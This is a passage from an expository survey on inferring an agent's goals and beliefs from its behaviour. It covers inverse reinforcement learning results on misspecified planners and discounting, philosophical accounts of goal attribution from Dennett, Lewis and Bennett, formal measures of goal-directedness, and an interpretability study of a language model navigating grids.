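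| Assumed that it was optimal apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the agents' biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. The researchers could do this without knowing any of the rewards, but then they had to start by assuming that the agents were close to optimal. With neither known rewards nor that assumption, the inferred rewards were almost useless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

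The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For optimal agents, an exact model of planning recovered 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, largely remove that loss by not modelling the planner. They train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which both are known. The network scored close to the best possible on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, and also worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations. They prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, no method can do better on average than theirs from the same behaviour.

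The guarantee requires people to behave the same way in the training examples as in later use. If the walker is careless only when she is late for work, a network trained on her weekday walks will misinterpret what she does at weekends. Someone also has to supply the true rewards for the training tasks. If a researcher pays people for correct answers but they also care about finishing quickly, the network will learn the wrong connection between behaviour and goals.

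Mistakes can make goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so its behaviour does not show which it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An analyst who knows about the optimism therefore learns more from the irrational agent.

### Does better prediction reveal the goal?

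The degenerate explanations can also predict what the agent will do in new situations. An indifferent planner that only stores the walker's past choices predicts nothing about what she will do in snow, but the analyst can give it any rule he likes, including the rule that follows from the best available account of her wants and mistakes. All five explanations can then make the same predictions in every state.

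The competing explanations still predict different behaviour if the agent's goal changes, because a planner indifferent to her goal would carry on as before. But to test this, the analyst would have to know when her goal had changed, and he cannot tell that from her behaviour without assuming something about her planner.

Shah and colleagues' results show that a method can predict an agent's actions well without inferring its goals well. They also tested how well each method predicted the agents' actions after the walls had moved but the rewards had stayed the same. The method that learned planner and rewards together from scratch predicted best for all 12 types of agent, with an accuracy of 62 to 73 per cent, compared with 56 to 64 per cent when the same method started from an optimal planner. But pursuing the rewards inferred from scratch earned the same 2.6 per cent of the maximum for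 every type of agent, which suggests that those rewards contained almost no information about what the agents wanted.

Predicting an agent's behaviour in new settings is difficult even when its goal is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments to maximise the chance of a good outcome. The system correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on its original patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two models of how blood pressure affects the outcome fit all the system's data, but a different treatment is best under each.

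| | Good outcome with treatment 0 | Good outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who knows a system's goal and assumes that it chooses optimally still cannot predict its choice in a new situation if he does not know which model it uses. Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which he can rule out some actions. The condition is easier to satisfy when the new situation was common among the original cases.

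### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

An analyst who cannot learn the planner might use a standard model and hope that small errors do not matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study the usual models. The simplest is optimality. Another is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to

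exp(β Q(s, a))

where Q is the highest expected total reward available after that action, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. If one of two actions is better by 1 and β is 2, the agent picks it 88 per cent of the time.

The optimality model assumes that the agent makes no errors. The Boltzmann model allows for some, and it leads to the correct optimal policy for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. In Shah and colleagues' grids, treating a Boltzmann-rational agent as optimal recovered only 8.5 per cent of the maximum reward, while the correct assumption recovered 90.7 per cent. But neither model suits the careless walker, who always takes the worse action under a grey sky. The Boltzmann model would imply that she likes to be without an umbrella on grey days.

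An error in β may lead the analyst to misjudge how strongly the agent prefers one policy to another, but it does not change which policy the analyst infers the agent prefers, because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a limit on how far an agent whose β has been misjudged falls short by the standard of the assumed β. This limit grows with the square of the relative error.

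Errors about how much the agent discounts the future are more dangerous. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, and let Φ be any function that gives a number to each state. The analyst can add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing the agent's behaviour, because along any path the additions cancel except for a constant that depends on where the agent starts. Researchers call this change potential shaping.

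Suppose the analyst thinks that γ is 0.91, and sets Φ to 1,000 in one room and 0 everywhere else. Entering the room then adds 910 to the reward, and leaving one step later subtracts 1,000, which is worth 910 at the time of entry. The visit adds nothing overall, so the agent's behaviour gives the analyst no reason to reject these numbers. But if γ is really 0.9, the same visit is worth 910 − 900 = 10. If everything the agent really cares about is worth about 1, a machine that pursued the inferred reward with the correct γ would keep the agent in the room for good.

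Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this can happen however small the error in γ. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies in the same order. With any of the standard models, an arbitrarily small error in γ can lead to a distance of about 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same is true of errors about how actions change the state.

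Small errors in measuring behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. If a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses A over B 50.1 per cent of the time, it slightly prefers A, but an analyst who measures 49.9 per cent will infer that it prefers B.

These results describe only what can go wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives a more optimistic result. Under certain conditions, small errors in the model of human behaviour lead to small errors in the inferred reward, and the paper confirms this for several simulated biases. Skalse and Abate object that the paper assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that it measures the distance between reward functions by their numerical values. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close by that measure but lead to opposite actions. The analyst could exclude in advance strange reward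 functions like the one with the room, but would have to be sure of not excluding the true one.

Assuming the wrong planner does not always produce a visible error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the calculation still produces a definite reward function, which need not be the agent's own. Sometimes a poor fit reveals the mistake. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver who paid more attention to some kinds of object than others, then tried to explain the driving with adjustable rewards, random errors and discounting, but without limits on attention. Even the best combination did not capture the driving. The problem was detectable because the study allowed only a limited class of reward functions.

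The agent may also still be learning how to get what it wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this case. If a newcomer to a town eats at a bad restaurant in her first week, she may not have found a better one yet.

### What does each assumption make detectable?

In the earlier betting example, a correct bet was worth 10, and no belief could justify taking a safe option worth 4. An analyst who knows these utilities can therefore tell that an agent who takes the safe option chose badly. If he is sure that she chooses optimally but does not know what the safe option is worth to her, he can conclude that it is worth at least 5, because under any belief one of the bets is worth at least that much. If he knows neither what the safe option is worth to her nor whether she chooses optimally, he learns nothing about her goal or her rationality.

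Goals can therefore be partly inferred once rationality is fixed, and richer data can narrow them down further. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that an analyst who knows the planner, the discount factor and the effects of actions can recover the reward function only up to potential shaping, however much behaviour is observed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that observing the agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects leaves only a constant unknown. If the planner is unknown, extra environments do not help in the same way, because an indifferent planner can follow a separate routine in each.

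The same survey shows how knowing an agent's goal helps researchers study its beliefs. A tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, so researchers can set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and use the player's choices to study beliefs about where to serve. They still have to restrict the form those beliefs may take.

All these inferences are harder when the agent had information that the analyst lacks. A doctor may withhold a standard drug because of something she noticed at the bedside that nobody recorded. Her decision then looks like a mistake, or like evidence that she cares little about the patient's recovery. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal, whereas de Oliveira and Lamba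 let the analyst suppose any information at all. If a small change is enough, a gap in the record is a plausible explanation. If a large change is needed, the analyst has more reason to suspect that the doctor made a mistake or wanted something else.

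## When is it justified to attribute a goal to an observed agent?

If a mouse turns left down a passage towards some cheese, its behaviour fits the goal of reaching the cheese, but it also fits a habit of turning left. Someone who says that the mouse wants the cheese expects it to turn right if the cheese is moved to the right, and to look for another route if a door closes. Saying that an agent has a goal, and not merely that its behaviour fits one, therefore involves at least predicting what it would do in other circumstances. Philosophers disagree about whether it also implies something about the agent's internal workings.

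### What is it to have a goal?

Many economists assign a utility function to a shopper only to summarise her choices, and take no view on what goes on in her head. If the function fits, they see no further question about whether she really has it. But a summary of past choices gives little reason to expect the function to fit choices of a different kind.

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, attributing goals to a system is justified when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. In the method that *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) calls the intentional stance, the observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense.

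This seems to count too many things as having goals. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the observer already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to match, so the intentional stance gave the observer no new predictions.

Another objection, from Robert Nozick, is that Martians who could predict every movement of every particle in a human body would have no use for the intentional stance, so perhaps people have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares in General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market, and only an observer who sees them as ways of ordering shares can see what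 they have in common. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person could predict equally well, in which case there may be no further fact about which is right, though he thinks this hardly ever matters in practice.

David Lewis allowed the interpreter far more evidence. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what would have happened in other circumstances, and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The answer is limited by a principle of charity, which requires Karl to believe and want roughly what we would in his place, and by a second principle, which requires his beliefs and desires to make his behaviour rational. Donald Davidson also held that nobody can interpret a speaker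 without assuming that she is largely rational and has mostly true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses these views alongside W. V. Quine's argument that no interpretation is ever uniquely correct.

Under the principle of charity, we assume that an agent wants what we would want in its place. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann found to be unavoidable. It lets us reject the theory that a walker wants to get soaked and keeps failing, because few of us would want that. It is less useful for a spider or a chess program, because it is hard to say what we would want in their place.

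Others think that goals are inner states and that choices are only evidence of them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a goal as a mental state that directs behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it and combines with other goals and new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury can form the goal of running it uninjured. If she then learns that her shoes are bad for her knees, she will change them, though nobody has trained her to do so. A fixed habit of running every morning would not lead her to change them.

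### Choices do not reveal what kind of belief an agent has

If beliefs are inner states, an analyst also has to ask whether his mathematical description matches them. Suppose the walker takes her umbrella because she gives rain a probability of 0.6. A second analyst says that her degrees of belief are 0.36 for rain and 0.16 for no rain, and that she weights each utility by the square root of her degree of belief. His numbers add up to 0.52, so they are not probabilities, but their square roots are 0.6 and 0.4, so he predicts the same choices whatever the options.

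Zynda (2000) makes the general point in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. Savage's theorem and others like it show that an agent with suitable preferences can be described as having probabilities. But unless the analyst assumes that she maximises expected utility, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. The earlier trade-off between beliefs and utilities left open which probabilities an agent had, and Zynda's argument also leaves open whether she has any.

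An economist who wants a summary of choices can reasonably say that the two analysts disagree only about units, like people who measure temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. That answer is less satisfying for someone who thinks the numbers measure how confident the walker is, because then at most one analyst has the right scale, and we cannot tell which from her choices.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It compares two families of explanation for how an object moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" reacts to its surroundings, so each move depends only on its last move and what is in the next cell. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, but makes a wrong move with some fixed probability.

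Each family gives the observed path a probability, averaged over all the possible reactions for devices, and over all the goals and error rates for agents. If the analyst starts with no preference between the families, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agents) / [P(path | agents) + P(path | devices)]

Averaging penalises flexible families, because a family that can fit almost any path spreads its probability over all of them, leaving little for the one that occurred. The table shows minus the logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

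| Path | Devices | Agents | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 100% |
| Heads for one balloon, then another, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 100% |
| The same path, if agents may not change goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Almost 0 |
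| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

When the object goes straight to a balloon, its path is about 940 times as probable under the agent family as under the device family. When it changes direction halfway, the conclusion depends on which explanations the analyst allows. He concludes that the object is a device if he assumes that agents never change goals, but is almost certain that it is an agent if he allows for such a change.

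For the random path, the calculation gives a 92 per cent probability that the object is a device. But a third explanation, that the object picks each of the four directions with equal probability, would have scored 138.6, better than either of the other two. A high probability that an object is an agent therefore means only that goals explain its path better than the particular rules considered.

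Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing every possible computer program as a device, with shorter programs more probable. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so the evidence can never favour agents over devices by more than a fixed factor. The analyst can avoid this by also penalising slow programs, but if agents' planning time is not penalised, almost everything may then look like an agent. As one remedy, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. They accept that the result is a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge and on what the observer finds simple.

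### How much does a goal help to predict?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it compares a goal with pure chance instead of with a rule. In its example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The paper asks how well we can predict the mouse's moves by supposing that it wants the cheese.

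They do not assume that the mouse is competent. For every level of success it could achieve, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, and then keep whichever version predicts the mouse best. With a single decision, these versions are the Boltzmann policies π_β from inverse reinforcement learning, so the score is

max_β E[log π_β(a | s)] − log(1/n)

where a is the action, s is what the agent sees, n is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the agent actually does. The best version for this mouse also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they provide more evidence.

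A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an analyst could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Under either scoring, the mouse's behaviour is not accidental, but the score alone does not show whether the mouse hates cheese or loves it and always chooses wrongly.

An analyst who does not know the goal can search a class of utility functions and report the highest score, but that score depends on the class. If utility may depend on the agent's own actions, every agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative. They suggest defining utility over outcomes instead, such as where the mouse ends up. But if the analyst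 leaves out the outcome the agent is pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low.

Even in a sensible class of utility functions, the one that scores highest can represent the wrong goal. In one experiment, simulated agents crossed a grid to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. As the goal area was enlarged, the agents' score for the true goal fell, because more ways of behaving would have reached it. The highest score among all the utility functions searched stayed above the score for the true goal. The agents always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a function that rewarded only that part predicted their behaviour better than the true one did.

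Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this problem has no general solution. Adding a condition to a goal produces another goal, and the observed behaviour will often fit both. For example, a mouse that approaches a piece of cheese may want that particular piece or any cheese, and it may or may not still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. They also object that the measure treats the agent's surroundings as if they contained no other agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, a move away from it might be a bluff or a mistake, and the analyst has to model what each mouse expects the other to do.

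Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett would agree that the analyst chooses the model but insist that its success is a matter of fact. Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions also have practical answers, since an experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece and watch what the agent does. But no experimenter can test every distinction that someone might draw, so a goal attributed from behaviour is always somewhat vague.

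### Thermostats, made-to-measure goals and plain mistakes

A thermostat that turns on the boiler whenever the room is below 18 degrees behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 18 degrees. Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge" because the rule and the goal are about equally easy to state. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, however, gives it the highest possible score for each decision if utility depends on how close the room is to 18 degrees. The thermostat then always makes the better choice, and the measure compares the goal only with chance, not with the simple rule.

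Dennett counts the thermostat as a system with beliefs, though a barely interesting one. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it makes its states about heat in particular. Engineers could give it a camera to spot shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition would make the device harder to use for anything else, and its states harder to interpret as being about anything but the temperature of the room it heats.

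The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter test, the "unity condition", in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. The goal of finding food unifies this behaviour in a way that a mechanical account would not. An ordinary thermostat fails the test because one mechanism explains everything it does, and a goal would add no unity.

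Goals that an analyst invents to fit the behaviour do badly on most of these accounts. An example is the earlier utility function that gives the walker a point each time she follows her own rule. To Dennett, this is like saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is. In the general version of *Agents and Devices*, the function takes about as long to write down as the rule it copies, so the agent explanation has no advantage, and it loses if goals carry a double penalty. Lewis's principle of charity would exclude the function because nobody else wants such a thing. But the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues would give it the maximum score if the analyst let utility depend on her actions, so the measure excludes such goals only if he chooses the class of utility functions carefully.

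An agent may have a plausible goal but take a truly dominated sequence of actions, which no information could justify. The analyst must then give up either the utility function or the assumption that the agent chose optimally. Lewis's demand for rational behaviour favours changing the utility function, for example by supposing that a firm that waits too long enjoys keeping its options open, though charity may favour concluding that the firm made a mistake. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and weakens that assumption as the evidence requires. He thinks that even in mild and familiar cases, such as when someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive herself, there is no fact about exactly what she believes.

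Both formal proposals can attribute a goal to an agent that makes mistakes in pursuing it. The object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon could have reached it in 36, and an optimal agent that knew the map and preferred to arrive sooner would have taken the shorter route. The object still counts as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction would have led there. The mouse that turns away from visible cheese one time in five also keeps a positive score. A single dominated sequence of actions is therefore strong evidence that an agent is not perfectly rational, but weak evidence that it lacks the goal. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, a different goal explains its behaviour better.

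### Predicting what the agent will do elsewhere

A goal that has predicted an agent well in familiar settings may predict little in new ones. In the earlier example from Bellot and colleagues, an observer tries to predict which of two treatments a medical AI system would choose when a second drug holds patients' blood pressure at a particular level. How much the observer can learn from the system's past behaviour depends on how many of the original patients already had that blood pressure.

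Of every 100 original patients, 40 already had blood pressure at that level. All 40 would do well with treatment 1, and 20 of them would do well with treatment 0. The data do not show how the other 60 would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. At one extreme, the system may believe that all 60 would do well only with treatment 1, in which case treatment 1 would be better by (20 + 60)/100, or 80 percentage points. At the other, it may believe that all 60 would do well only with treatment 0, in which case the difference would be (20 − 60)/100, making treatment 1 worse by 40 points. Both beliefs fit everything the system has done, so an observer cannot rule out either choice of treatment.

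If 80 of the 100 patients had already had that blood pressure, and all 80 would do well with treatment 1 but only 40 of them with treatment 0, the unknown group would shrink to 20. Treatment 1 would then be better by at least 20 percentage points whatever the system believed about the other 20 patients, so an observer could predict the system's choice.

This calculation assumes that the system's beliefs match the data, that it chooses optimally, and that its goal is the one the observer assumes. Bellot and colleagues show that the range widens as these assumptions weaken. Suppose the system pursues its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that when the recorded outcome is good, the system's idea agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. In the original example, treatment 1 could be worse by as much as 64 points instead of 40. If the observer doesn't know how the two ideas of health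 are related, they can infer nothing about the choice from past behaviour. The same is true if the system learns that something about its patients has changed but not how.

Some intentions cannot be inferred from behaviour at all. One definition of fairness requires that a patient would have done equally well if she had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that no one can ever tell from a system's behaviour whether it believes its decisions meet this standard, because any behaviour is consistent both with beliefs under which the decisions are fair and with beliefs under which they are unfair.

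### Changing the agent's surroundings

Observing the agent in more settings can remove much of this uncertainty. For example, an experimenter could ask the medical system to choose one treatment for a whole group of patients. A share m of them take the second drug, and treatment 0 is better by 30 points for the rest. If the system switches to treatment 1 once m passes one third, it must believe that treatment 1 is better by 60 points for patients on the drug, because ⅓ × 60 = ⅔ × 30.

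*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that generalises this idea. If an agent with a known utility function chooses optimally across a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings, an analyst can recover from its choices exactly how it thinks the relevant parts of the world affect each other. In a related result, the analyst gives the agent many different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that result to agents that choose partly at random. The estimate is less accurate for these agents but improves as the goals require longer plans.

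These methods depend on the agent's competence. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent performs badly on some set of goals, an analyst can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour counts as good performance. The analyst could then mistake an incompetent agent for a competent one with strange beliefs.

Interventions also separate goals from habits that happen to serve them. If someone rewires a thermostat so that its switch turns on a cooler, it will make a cold room colder. *Math for AI safety* points out that a thermostat pursues its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. An agent that noticed the change and found another way to warm the room would give much better evidence that it wanted warmth. Zachary Kenton and colleagues used interventions of this kind in 2023 to define agents, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions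 might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure covers only the situations an agent normally meets, so two agents that behave almost identically can get very different scores if a single early choice leads them to different situations.

### Looking inside

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it does not want to, cannot, or is wrong about where the goal is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI language model, to move through grids towards a goal square, and gave it the whole map as text.

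In open grids, all the model's moves were optimal, compared with 67 per cent in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not simply favouring one direction. But when the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An analyst who saw only the wrong moves might have concluded that its goal was to collect keys.

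The researchers then trained a separate small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions got only about three-quarters of the cells right, but they usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from the model's inaccurate representation of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

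That interpretation is reasonable, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a wrong move would match an inaccurate map by chance. There are only four directions, and two are often equally good. The reconstructed maps also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall, with 82.5 per cent of moves optimal on those maps and about 87 per cent on the real grid.

A map that researchers can read from a model's activity may play no part in its decisions. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. If the model had been using the part they replaced, its moves should have changed. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The experiment therefore did not establish that the model uses the decoded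 map to choose its moves.

*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) distinguishes behavioural, functional and causal evidence, and proposes that researchers write about a model's intentions only if they have changed something inside it and observed the effect they predicted. Researchers with only behavioural evidence should say what the model did and list other explanations, such as confusion or role-play. This rule suits people who think of goals as inner states. Dennett would find it too strict, since we can predict that a stockbroker will place an order without examining his brain. But even on his view, internal evidence is useful when two goals predict the same behaviour in every test so far but different behaviour in a situation that nobody can safely try.
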